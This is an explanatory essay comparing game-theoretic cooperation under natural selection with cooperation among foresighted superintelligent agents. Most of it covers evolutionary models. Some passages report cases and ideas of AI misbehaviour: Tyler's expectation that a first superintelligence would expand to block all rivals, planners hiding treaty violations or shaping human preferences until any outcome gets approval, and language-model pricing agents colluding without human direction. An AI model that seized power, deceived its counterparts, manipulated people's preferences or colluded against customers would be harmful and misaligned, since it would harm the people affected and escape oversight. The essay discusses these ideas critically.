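# Would a Superintelligence That Plans Ahead Find Win-Win Outcomes More Often Than Blind Evolution Does?

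## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common in a population when they lead to more offspring. It involves no plan, so a variant spreads if it reproduces better than its rivals now, whatever that later does to the population. A population can therefore end up in a state where every member does worse than it would under some other arrangement. In *The Origins of Virtue*, Matt Ridley gives the example of a rainforest, where trees spend most of their energy growing towards the sky instead of reproducing. Every tree would be better off if they could all agree on a maximum height of ten feet, but trees cannot make agreements.

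A superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, could in principle recognise a trap like this and plan a way out. Some writers infer that superintelligent agents would find and keep arrangements that benefit everyone more often than natural selection has. Others answer that an agent able to plan cooperation can also plan deception, conquest, or an attack on a rival while it is still weak.

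### Who makes the claim

The futurist Adam Ford says that an intelligent nature "would go straight to complex agents that cooperate". This implies that the long history of predators, parasites and arms races was not needed to produce such agents, and that a designer who could plan ahead would have skipped it.

Tim Tyler, an essayist on evolution and machine intelligence, argues the point more fully in *The Second Superintelligence*. He calls natural selection "a very stupid optimisation strategy", which engineers use only when they can find nothing better. Even so, he observes, it has repeatedly produced cooperation, combining cells into bodies and insects into colonies. He expects superintelligent machines to carry this trend through to universal cooperation, but he means cooperation among the parts of a single superintelligence, because he thinks the first one will expand so fast that no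 competitor gets started. If two arose together, he thinks they would probably have incompatible goals and fight. He would prefer one to win unopposed, since fewer people might be hurt. His argument therefore doesn't support the idea that two superintelligences with different goals would strike a deal.

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a bolder version of the claim. It describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state that complex systems tend towards from many starting points, and defection as a pathological exception. Its prediction covers only systems descended from today's language models, which the post describes as likely to carry the deep structure of human values. Its conclusion therefore depends on inherited values as well as planning.

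Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that if resources are about to grow a thousandfold, the difference between getting 50% and 90% of them looks small compared with the gain from taking part at all. Suppose two parties each hold half of what exists today, and that value rises with the natural logarithm of resources, a common assumption in economics. A party then gains 6.9 units of value by keeping half of the enlarged total and 7.5 by seizing 90%. If a failed attempt to seize 90% would forfeit all the growth, the party should try only if its chance of success is above 92%. This argument requires agents that can foresee the growth, which blind selection cannot do. It also requires agents that value additional resources less as they acquire more, which foresight does not guarantee.

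The biologist Richard Dawkins made both the claim and its main objection long before any of these, but about people instead of machines. In the chapter on aggression in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argues that humans can form pacts that benefit every member, even where natural selection would destroy them, because each member can use "conscious foresight" to see that keeping the rules serves its own long-term interest. He adds that even human pacts are liable to collapse through "treachery from within", because the short-term gain from cheating is a constant temptation.

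### Hawks and doves

Dawkins bases the point on a model from the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which pairs of animals of the same species compete for a resource. Hawks fight until they win or are seriously injured, while doves threaten but run away if the other animal attacks. Dawkins gives 50 points for winning, 0 for losing, −100 for serious injury and −10 for wasting time in a long contest. These points are payoffs, which measure how well a party does. Here they represent reproductive success.

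When two hawks meet, one gets 50 and the other −100, an average of −25 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 50 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, both lose 10 by posturing at length, so the winner gets 40 and the loser −10, an average of 15 each.

| Average payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −25 | 50 |
| a dove | 0 | 15 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk earns on average −25*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 75*p*, and a dove earns 15(1 − *p*). Hawks earn more than doves and multiply when they are rare, but they injure one another and decline when they are common. The shares stop changing when both types earn the same, at 50 − 75*p* = 15 − 15*p*, which gives *p* = 7/12. The replicator equation, the standard formula for how a successful type spreads, gives the same result. Every animal then averages 6.25. This mix is a Nash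 equilibrium, meaning that no animal can gain by changing only its own strategy.

It is also a poor result for every animal in it, because they would average 15 if they were all doves. Raising every animal's average from 6.25 to 15 is a win-win outcome, which economists call a Pareto improvement because it leaves no party worse off and at least one better off.

The average payoff is still higher with a few hawks than with all doves. It is 15 + 20*p* − 60*p*², where *p* is the share of hawks, and it peaks at 16.67 when *p* = 1/6. A few hawks raise the average because a hawk and a dove settle their contest without injury or wasted time, so they get 50 points between them, while two doves get 30. But the extra points go to the hawks, which average 37.5 in that mix. The doves average 12.5, less than the 15 they had when everyone was a dove. An interaction is positive-sum when its total gain can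 be greater than zero, however the parties share it. Going from all doves to one-sixth hawks raises the total but makes five animals in six worse off, so a positive-sum change need not be a win-win. This one becomes a win-win if the animals take turns, each playing hawk in one contest out of six.

Neither population would last under selection. A single hawk among doves earns 50 points a contest while the doves earn 15, so its descendants spread until the population returns to 7/12 hawks and 6.25 points. A smaller reduction in hawks would not last either. With hawks at one half, everybody does better than at the equilibrium, but hawks earn 12.5 and doves 7.5, so hawks increase again.

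Selection can do better than this if the animals have a cue to base their behaviour on. In the same chapter Dawkins considers the rule "attack if you are the resident, retreat if you are the intruder". With the payoffs above, and each animal resident half the time, two followers of the rule average 25, which is more than the best mix of hawks and doves achieves. The rule is also stable, because a hawk among rule-followers averages 12.5 and a dove 7.5. Blind selection can therefore settle on a better arrangement than the pact of doves. Any comparison between a clever planner and selection at its worst will exaggerate the planner's advantage.

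### The prisoner's dilemma

In the hawk-dove game, the danger of injury somewhat limits aggression, since the best reply to a hawk is to back down. The prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the literature on cooperation, has no such limit. Two parties simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

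Each party scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Ridley's trees are in this position, where growing tall is defecting.

A rising total is poor evidence of mutual benefit. With the same payoffs, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6 and benefits both parties. A move to one-sided exploitation instead also raises the total, to 5, but the exploited party drops from 1 to 0. An agent trying to raise the total, or its own score, could count that move as progress.

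### What foresight consists of

Foresight here means choosing actions by their predicted later effects. It combines three abilities that an agent can have to different degrees: giving weight to the future, modelling how others will respond, and searching over whole plans.

Dawkins's pact-makers rely on giving weight to the future. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party that cares only about today defects against a cooperator to gain 2 extra points. A party that expects to meet the same partner again, and cares about those meetings, may give up those points and cooperate.

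That restraint makes sense only if the party expects cheating to lose it later cooperation, which requires a model of how others will respond. But a party with a good model can also foresee when a particular partner will not notice the cheating or will be unable to retaliate.

Searching over whole plans means judging a sequence of steps by where it ends, even if one of the steps is a loss. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster treats the inability to do this as the defining limit of natural selection. He pictures an evolving population as a machine that receives small random mutations and accepts each one that immediately raises reproductive success. It stops when no available mutation would raise reproductive success further, at a local maximum that may be far below the highest one.

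Natural selection cannot wait, meaning it cannot pass up an improvement now to get a larger one later. To put numbers on Elster's example, suppose form A of a protein has a fitness of 10, B has 11 and C has 15. One mutation can turn A into B or C, but no single mutation turns B into C. If B appears first, it spreads through the population, and C is no longer one mutation away. Natural selection also cannot use an indirect strategy, which means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. If B instead has a fitness of 8 and the only path to C runs through B, selection eliminates B and the population stays at 10. People routinely wait and use indirect strategies. They invest, giving up consumption now for more later, and they grant patents, which slow the spread of inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread.

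Elster allows that natural selection sometimes reaches the highest peak, and denies only that anyone may presume it does. He treats strategic behaviour, in which each party takes the others' reasoning into account, as a separate human capacity that needs its own argument. This distinction matters for superintelligence because a planner that can cross a valley to reach a higher peak has solved a problem about its own path. Hawks and doves are stuck because each gains by acting in a way that keeps them all from a better state, even though that state isn't hidden and no unfavourable mutation blocks the way. Better search helps them only if it finds a way to change what the parties gain.

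Tyler argues in *Evolution Sees!* that evolution was blind only in its early stages. Once animals had brains, their choice of mates brought prediction into selection, and once there were engineers, design brought it into variation. He is right that human history is not a clean example of a process without foresight, so the comparison has to be with blind selection in a strict sense, meaning a process that keeps variants by how well they reproduce now, with no representation of where a change leads. His suggestion that evolution as a whole predicts well because so many organisms do is weaker. A thousand animals may each accurately foresee the coming winter without choosing, individually or together, how the population will turn out.

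The ability to plan does not determine an agent's goals. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence could know which goals are morally right and be able to reconsider its own, yet in most situations have no instrumental reason to change its goals to match.

### Four questions in one

Whether a superintelligence would find win-win outcomes more often than evolution does depends on which situations are counted. Selection has acted on relatives, neighbours and strangers in widely varying proportions, and nobody knows what mix of encounters superintelligent agents would face. A fairer test compares the outcomes that blind selection and planners reach in the same game with the same payoffs. Even then, "finding" a win-win can mean several things, and a planner may succeed in one sense but fail in another.

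One question is whether anybody discovers the better arrangement. Finding it takes a few lines of algebra in the hawk-dove game, but may be the hardest part in a treaty with hundreds of clauses or a technology nobody has invented yet. The case for superintelligence is strongest here, because selection lacks Elster's waiting and indirect strategies.

Discovering a win-win arrangement does not guarantee that the parties will reach it. At 7/12 hawks, a hawk that switches to dove alone still earns 6.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who starts cooperating alone drops from 1 to 0. Either someone must move first, for no gain or at a loss, or everyone must move together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this difficulty. In its example, competing AI systems book restaurant tables. Each learns to make phantom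 reservations for its users, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Tables end up empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system has done its own task flawlessly. Such situations usually have several equilibria, some much better than others, and Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches the good ones.

They give three reasons why a superintelligence might fail to predict all this: its own arrival creates situations with no precedent to learn from, people change their behaviour once they know something is predicting it, and the number of possible joint responses grows too fast to compute. These are good reasons to doubt perfect prediction, but they are weaker against the claim that a superintelligence would find win-win outcomes more often than evolution does. Blind selection predicts nothing, so a planner with even a rough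 model of its neighbours might still reach the better equilibrium more often.

Dawkins worries about whether the parties will then keep to the arrangement, and he uses petrol prices as an example. Garage owners all profit if they agree on a high price. Sooner or later one of them undercuts the rest for a quick profit, the neighbours follow, and the agreement collapses. The owners then foresee the benefits of cooperating again and form a new agreement. A single observation could show either perfect cooperation or none, so a test has to run long enough for someone to be tempted to break the pact. It also has to record how long the pact lasts and whether the parties can rebuild it.

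The petrol ring also shows that whether an outcome is a win-win depends on who is counted. The garages gain at the drivers' expense, and unequal power makes it easier to leave such losers out of the count. Suppose two sellers move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, gaining 2 points each, and their customers lose 6 between them. Sellers and customers together are then 2 points worse off. Trivedi and colleagues cite a similar case in software, in which pricing agents built on language models settled, without human direction, on prices above the competitive level. Tyler's universal cooperation raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the competitors that the first superintelligence shuts out are no longer there to be asked whether they gained.

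Asking everyone affected does not fully solve the problem either. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people's preferences form partly through their dealings with the systems that serve them, so a system that satisfies those preferences may also have produced them. A superintelligence good enough at shaping preferences could get people to approve of almost any outcome. Whoever scores the test has to decide in advance whose preferences count, and whether to use the ones they held before or after the system arrived.

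## How natural selection produces cooperation without foresight

A fair test should compare the planner with natural selection at its best. Without foresight by any participant, selection has joined genes into genomes, cells into bodies and insects into colonies, and has paired legumes with soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. Yet in the simplest mathematical model of selection, cooperators always die out. They survive only if some additional mechanism directs the benefits of cooperation back to them.

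### Why cooperators die out

In a simple model, members of a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector against a cooperator, who gets 0. If *p* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3*p* on average and a defector earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The population average is 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

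The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) converts payoffs into population change with a simple rule. A type's share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by its own payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Write *W*c for the cooperators' payoff and *W* for the average. When shares change only slightly between generations, the rule becomes the replicator equation:

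d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*W*c − *W*)/*W*

A type spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Cooperators always earn less here, because 3*p* is smaller than 1 + 4*p* whatever *p* is. Starting from 90% cooperators, the generation-by-generation rule gives these figures:

| Generation | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
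| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

In every generation, selection favors individuals with the higher payoff, yet the average payoff falls. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved that selection raises average fitness when each type has a fixed fitness. As Nowak (2006) explains in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, this theorem doesn't apply here, because an individual's fitness in this game depends on how many others cooperate.

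### How tit-for-tat gets started

The outcome can change if the same two individuals may meet again. Axelrod (1984), a political scientist, titled the part of his book on biology "Cooperation Without Friendship or Foresight". Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won his computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using it has to remember only one move and doesn't have to forecast anything.

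*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) analyzes how tit-for-tat fares against constant defection. The result depends on the continuation probability *w*, the chance that a pair plays another round after each one. At *w* = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, and two defectors each earn 1. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 5 in the first round and the tit-for-tat player earns 0, then both earn 1 in each remaining round.

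| Average total to | against tit-for-tat | against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| constant defection | 14 | 10 |

If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, they average 9 + 21*x* and the defectors average 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat does better, and so spreads, only when *x* is greater than 1/17, or about 6% of the population. This threshold is (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1), which falls as relationships get longer, from one half at *w* = 0.6 to 1/197 at *w* = 0.99. At *w* = 0.5 or below, tit-for-tat can't spread at all.

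Above the threshold, selection raises the population from 10 points a pairing to 30 by replacing the defectors, so their lineages don't share the gain. Below the threshold, it eliminates tit-for-tat, even though everyone would do better if enough players switched to it together. In a population of 1,000, about 60 would have to switch, and a single mutant can't delay its switch until 59 others switch too.

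A rare cooperative strategy can spread among defectors by luck. In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by accident, so a rare type can become more common by chance. A mutation that doesn't affect fitness eventually takes over a population of *N* individuals with probability 1/*N*. Nowak shows that an invader has a better chance than this if it earns more than the residents when it makes up a third of the population. Tit-for-tat passes this test, earning 16 at that point while defectors earn 11.3. The test assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. In a population of 1,000, an invader can also beat the neutral odds of 1 in 1,000 and still fail nearly every time. But mutations keep occurring, so the strategy gets more chances to spread.

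The other way for rare cooperators to start spreading is clustering. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, mentions it alongside the chance appearance of several cooperators at once. Suppose tit-for-tat players are very rare but have a fraction *f* of their encounters with one another, perhaps because offspring settle near their parents. They average 9 + 21*f*, while defectors, who almost never meet them, average 10. Tit-for-tat then spreads if *f* exceeds 1/21, however few players use it.

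A single mistaken defection can set off a long run of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, and in Nowak's account more forgiving strategies replace tit-for-tat. Selection also tends to remove extortionate strategies, which ensure that a player either outscores its partner or leaves both with the payoff for mutual defection. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), a thousand simulated populations of 100 players started with extortionate strategies and evolved towards generous ones, which punish defection only mildly and accept a lower score than a defecting partner. Two extortioners cannot both outscore each other, so they end up with the payoff for mutual defection, while two generous players get the full benefit of cooperation. Selection against extortion fails in very small populations. It also depends on extortioners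 meeting each other, which need not happen when only two parties are involved.

### Five rules

Repeated meetings are one of five mechanisms in Nowak's review. He uses a simplified dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give someone else a benefit *b*, and derives a condition for each mechanism. The last column here shows each condition when the benefit is three times the cost.

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | When *b* = 3*c* |
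|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is genetic relatedness | full siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of meeting again | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
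| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | *n* less than twice *m* |

Sterile worker ants are the standard example of kin selection. A worker leaves no offspring, but she helps her mother, the queen, raise young that carry many of the worker's genes. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse one another's calves, which may be an example of direct reciprocity. However, the full title of *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* (2023) names both direct reciprocity and a second rule, under which a mother who has received help from anyone becomes more likely to help anyone. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether Nowak's rule applies.

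Indirect reciprocity is found mostly in humans, because spreading reputations widely takes language. But Nowak cites work on cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish and sometimes cheat by biting healthy tissue. Fish waiting for a turn prefer a cleaner they have seen behave well. Network reciprocity may occur in tumours, where a cell that releases growth factors mostly helps its neighbours. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers all five mechanisms as explanations of cooperation in cancer. Group selection may have acted on the earliest cells. If molecules in one compartment helped each other replicate, that compartment would grow and split sooner than its rivals, even if freeloading molecules did best within each compartment. Nobody can observe those cells, and biologists still dispute how much group selection explains.

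These thresholds are simpler than real ones because, in Nowak's simplified game, a player gains the same amount by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects. Taylor and Nowak drop that assumption. Their method for relatives adds the partner's payoff, weighted by relatedness, to an individual's own, then divides by one plus the relatedness. For full siblings and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating against a defector is worth 1.67 and defecting is worth 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 3.33. Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at two-thirds cooperators and averages 2.56 points. Strangers playing the same game end at 1 and universal cooperation would bring 3, so blind selection among siblings captures more than three-quarters of the available gain.

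### The major transitions

Selection's largest successes are what John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions in evolution, in which things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their original 1995 list of eight transitions, from replicating molecules in compartments to human societies. In each new unit, a part that copied itself at the expense of the rest could spread and wreck the whole. The dates below are approximate.

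| New unit | When | What limits conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes made of genes | by about 3.5 billion years ago | linked genes copy at the same time |
| Eukaryotic cells, which contain a nucleus and mitochondria | roughly 2 billion years ago | mitochondria pass to the next generation inside their host |
| Multicellular bodies | red algae about 1 billion years ago, animals at least 600 million | all the cells descend from one |
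| Colonies of ants and termites | more than 100 million years ago | helpers raise their full siblings |

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, found that active repression of competition played a fairly minor role at many key points, and that the way a group forms mattered more. Some partnerships do involve a kind of policing. Squid expel symbiotic bacteria that fail to glow, and legumes give more resources to bacteria that supply more nitrogen. But every lineage that became permanently multicellular did so by having daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the group a clone with little internal conflict. Slime moulds form bodies by gathering separate cells, and although those cells are often close relatives, the bodies have only ever been temporary. Permanent insect colonies began with mothers who mated with one male for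 life, so that a helper was on average as closely related to a sibling as to her own young.

Multicellular bodies and insect colonies formed when relatives joined together. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* calls such unions fraternal and unions of unrelated partners egalitarian, following the biologist David Queller. The eukaryotic cell is the leading egalitarian example, and it is a closer parallel than the fraternal cases to a bargain between agents with different goals. Even there, the interests of the mitochondria and their host cell converged because neither could reproduce without the other any longer. Selection produced this dependence without comparing it with any alternative, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

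Whether an evolutionary transition is a win-win outcome depends on whether the parties are genes or individuals. A worker ant's genes may leave more copies than they would if she bred alone, so a biologist who counts genes can call the colony a mutual gain. But the worker herself leaves no descendants, so most of the colony's members lose if the measure is individual reproduction.

The journalist Robert Wright argues in *Nonzero* (2000) that evolution and human history share a direction, because new ways for genes, organisms and societies to benefit from positive-sum interactions keep arising. He thinks rivalry speeds this up, since groups that cooperate well internally tend to beat groups that don't. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had explained growing complexity differently in *Full House* (1996). He argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so even undirected change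 would produce some organisms that were more complex. He also noted that most living things are still bacteria.

Critics have also questioned whether human society belongs on the list. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that it fails the test of merging free-living beings into a new individual. West and colleagues agree, since people can reproduce outside any particular group and have plenty of conflict within it. Even if society passed the test, people might not benefit. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe a proposal that society could become a higher-level unit that dominates people much as an organism dominates its cells. Wright may be right that cooperation keeps growing in scale, but scale alone is weak evidence that the members are better off.

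### Where selection fails

Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who wrote *The Darwinian Trap*, calls a selection pressure for behavior that harms others a "Darwinian demon" and a selection pressure for mutually beneficial cooperation a "Darwinian angel". In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Darwinian Demons* (2025), his angels are the cooperation of molecules in a metabolism, genes in a genome, cells in a body and people in a society. His demons include predators, cancer, viruses and species that destroy what they live on. In biology, the two groups are harder to separate than these examples suggest.

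Most genes in a sexually reproducing animal have an even chance of reaching each offspring, so a gene usually does well only if its carrier does. But some genes have better than even odds. In house mice, a male with one copy of a block of genes called the t haplotype passes it to around 90% of his young, although males with two copies die early or are sterile. A gene that reached 90% of its carriers' offspring through either sex would spread from rarity even if carriers had 44% fewer offspring than other animals, because 0.9 × 0.56 is slightly more than one half.

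Viruses are demons if judged by the harm they do to their hosts, but their history is more mixed. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* traces genetic parasites back to the first replicators and gives them a role in the major transitions at least as far as the origin of multicellular life. Cancer fits Rönn's description well, since a tumour's cells multiply at the body's expense and nearly always die with it. Those cells may still cooperate with one another, as in the growth-factor example, so the same behaviour can be both cooperation among cells and defection against the body.

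An end to predation would not be a win-win outcome, because a lion that stopped hunting would starve. But predators and prey could both gain from scaling back their arms race. Some rough-skinned newts in western North America carry enough poison to kill several people, because the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance, and the most resistant snakes crawl more slowly. If poison and resistance fell in step, the snakes could catch as many newts as before, and both species would carry less of a burden. Selection doesn't produce this outcome because a newt that became less poisonous first would be easier to eat.

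Rönn's most serious charge is that selection can drive a population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. He imagines predators that become so good at hunting that they eat all their prey and starve, and he reports that this tended to happen in simulations he wrote. Simple simulations overstate the danger if they leave out hiding places and alternative food, but experiments have produced the effect in bacteria. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) mixed cooperative strains of *Myxococcus xanthus*, which form spores together when they starve, with cheats that exploit them. Some cheats persisted, but in other cases the entire population went extinct.

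Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, suggests that selection can remedy this, because groups that destroy themselves disappear and more prudent groups take their place. Rönn agrees, but points out that this requires some groups to survive. Later selection can't correct a mistake that kills everything. Life's long survival offers little reassurance, because nobody would be around to study a planet where such a mistake had happened early.

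He goes too far when he says that algae or bacteria arguably caused four of six past mass extinctions. Geologists mostly blame volcanic eruptions for the extinction at the end of the Permian period and an asteroid for the one that ended the age of dinosaurs. A better example is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air as waste, and it was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. It also later made animals possible, and natural selection could not have taken either effect into account.

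### Can evolution learn?

Richard Watson and Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that natural selection, though blind, does not start afresh in every new environment. They compare evolution with the learning algorithms of computer science, starting from the idea that selection acts on the machinery of evolution as well as on its products. In *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), Watson, Mills and colleagues list three parts of that machinery that change over time: how organisms develop, which affects the variants that mutation can produce; how species relate to one another, which affects which traits selection favors; and how organisms reproduce, which affects what they inherit together. The last two bear directly on cooperation because they can change the game that the players are in.

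Development gives the clearest illustration. Suppose a species has lived through many environments, some favouring long legs and some short, but always four legs of equal length. Selection may come to favour a developmental system in which one gene sets the length of all four. If a new environment then favours legs longer than any before, a single mutation can produce them, whereas the older system would have needed four. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, observe that this readiness for unseen environments looks like foresight, and explain it as the discovery of regularities that past environments shared. Selection can also produce a "quick fix" that suits only past environments, much as a student can memorise answers without learning the method.

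A record of past environments can mislead when the environment changes. The one-gene system becomes a handicap if the next environment favours long front legs and short back ones. But people and machines also learn from the past and go wrong when the future differs, so this failure alone does not show that the record isn't a prediction. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* even describes genomes as stores of information used to "predict the state of the environment".

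More importantly, learning of this kind doesn't let selection wait or use indirect strategies, in Elster's sense. A lineage with a well-adapted developmental system may produce better mutations than its rivals, but selection still keeps or discards each one according to its present effect on reproduction. If a random mix of tit-for-tat players and defectors contains fewer than one tit-for-tat player in seventeen, selection acts against cooperation, whatever the lineage has learned from earlier environments.

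## When looking ahead creates cooperation and when it removes it

A planner can start cooperating without waiting for the population around it to change. It can work out whether it would gain more over the whole relationship by cooperating or by cheating, and choose accordingly. In some games, this comparison sustains cooperation between parties that care only about themselves. But if both sides know when the game will end, the same kind of reasoning can destroy cooperation.

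### The price of cheating

Suppose two self-interested planners play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting in every remaining round. As before, *w* is the chance that each round is followed by another.

A planner that keeps cooperating with such a partner expects a total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). If it cheats, it expects 5 now and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At *w* = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating 5.67. The two are equal at *w* = 0.5.

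For other payoffs, let *T* be the reward for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. Cooperation is worthwhile if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The condition is easy to meet when cheating gains little once and loses a lot in every later round.

Impatience makes this condition harder to meet. If a planner values a point in the next round half as much as a point now, it has to multiply *w* by one half. Even at *w* = 0.9, its effective *w* is 0.45, so it cheats. Slow detection has a similar effect. If the partner takes two rounds to notice a defection, the cheat collects 5 points twice, and *w* has to be at least 0.71. If it takes ten rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.93. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) derives the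 same condition for treaties between states, with the time it takes to detect a violation in place of the gap between rounds. He concludes that agreements are easier to enforce when the parties are patient and monitoring is quick. Superintelligent parties might monitor each other better than states do, but they might also hide violations better.

The minimum of 0.5 is also the point above which tit-for-tat can spread by natural selection, so foresight doesn't let cooperation survive in shorter relationships. It does help cooperation start. At *w* = 0.9, selection favours tit-for-tat only once more than one player in seventeen uses it, whereas a planner only has to believe there is more than a one-in-seventeen chance that its partner will reciprocate. With the ten-round totals given earlier, opening with cooperation risks 1 point and may gain 16. If two planners each put the chance at one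 in four, each expects 14.25 points from cooperating and 11 from defecting, so both cooperate from the first round even if neither has ever seen a cooperator.

### Too many equilibria

If two planners are each certain that the other will defect whatever happens, both will defect, and both will be right. Permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium, no matter how long the relationship is likely to last.

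Many other equilibria lie between permanent defection and full cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each of them more, on average, than they could secure without the other's cooperation. In this game, that minimum is 1 point a round.

For example, suppose player A cooperates in every round, player B defects in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect permanently. Over a long relationship, A averages 1.5 points a round and B averages 4. A could also defect when B does, but it would then earn only 1 point in every round from then on. The arrangement is an equilibrium if *w* is at least 0.84. It is a win-win compared with permanent defection, although A earns only half of what it would under full cooperation.

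Lopsided arrangements need a higher *w* than equal ones because the disadvantaged party has more reason to break them. Fearon finds the same for treaties, and also finds that more agreements become enforceable as the parties become more patient. Patience therefore makes more arrangements possible, both good and bad, but doesn't determine which one the parties reach. Two superintelligences could each know every equilibrium of their game and still need a way to settle on one.

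Natural selection has some advantage here because it tends to remove extortionate strategies from large populations. Two superintelligences may be the only pair of their kind, so there may be no better-adjusted pair to replace them if they settle into a bad equilibrium. But unlike genes, they could discuss the alternatives beforehand.

### A leader who looks one round ahead

Planners can also use foresight to make somebody else cooperate. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) models a subordinate who can shirk or produce a good worth *b*. Producing it lowers the subordinate's payoff by *c*. The leader takes a share θ of the good and can inspect the subordinate, which lowers the leader's payoff by *h*. If the leader catches and punishes the subordinate for shirking, the subordinate loses *d* and the leader loses a further *k*. The figures below use *b* = 4, θ = 0.5,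 *c* = 3, *h* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and *d* = 2.

| Subordinate | Leader | Subordinate gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| produces | inspects | (1 − θ)*b* − *c* = −1 | θ*b* − *h* = 1.5 |
| produces | doesn't inspect | (1 − θ)*b* − *c* = −1 | θ*b* = 2 |
| shirks | inspects | −*d* = −2 | −*h* − *k* = −1.5 |
| shirks | doesn't inspect | 0 | 0 |

In a single round the leader always saves money by not inspecting. The subordinate expects this and shirks, so both get 0.

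Perry and Gavrilets then give the leader a little foresight. The leader puts a weight ω on the next round's predicted payoff and 1 − ω on this round's, and predicts that the subordinate will produce next time if inspected now and shirk if not. Inspecting a shirker lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 now and raises the predicted payoff by 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if 2ω > 1.5(1 − ω), or ω > 0.43. Inspecting a subordinate who already produces lowers the current payoff by only 0.5, so ω > 0.20 is enough. In general, the threshold is (*h* + *k*)/(θ*b* + *h* + *k*) for inspecting a shirker and *h*/(θ*b* + *h*) for inspecting a producer.

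Below 0.20, the leader never inspects and the subordinate produces nothing. Above 0.43, the leader always inspects and the subordinate always produces. Between them, both outcomes are equilibria, because the leader will continue inspections that already work but won't start inspecting a subordinate who shirks.

When foresight succeeds, the leader's payoff rises from 0 to 1.5 and the subordinate's falls from 0 to −1. The total rises from 0 to 0.5, so the change is positive-sum, but it isn't a win-win. The subordinate produces only because shirking under inspection would be worse.

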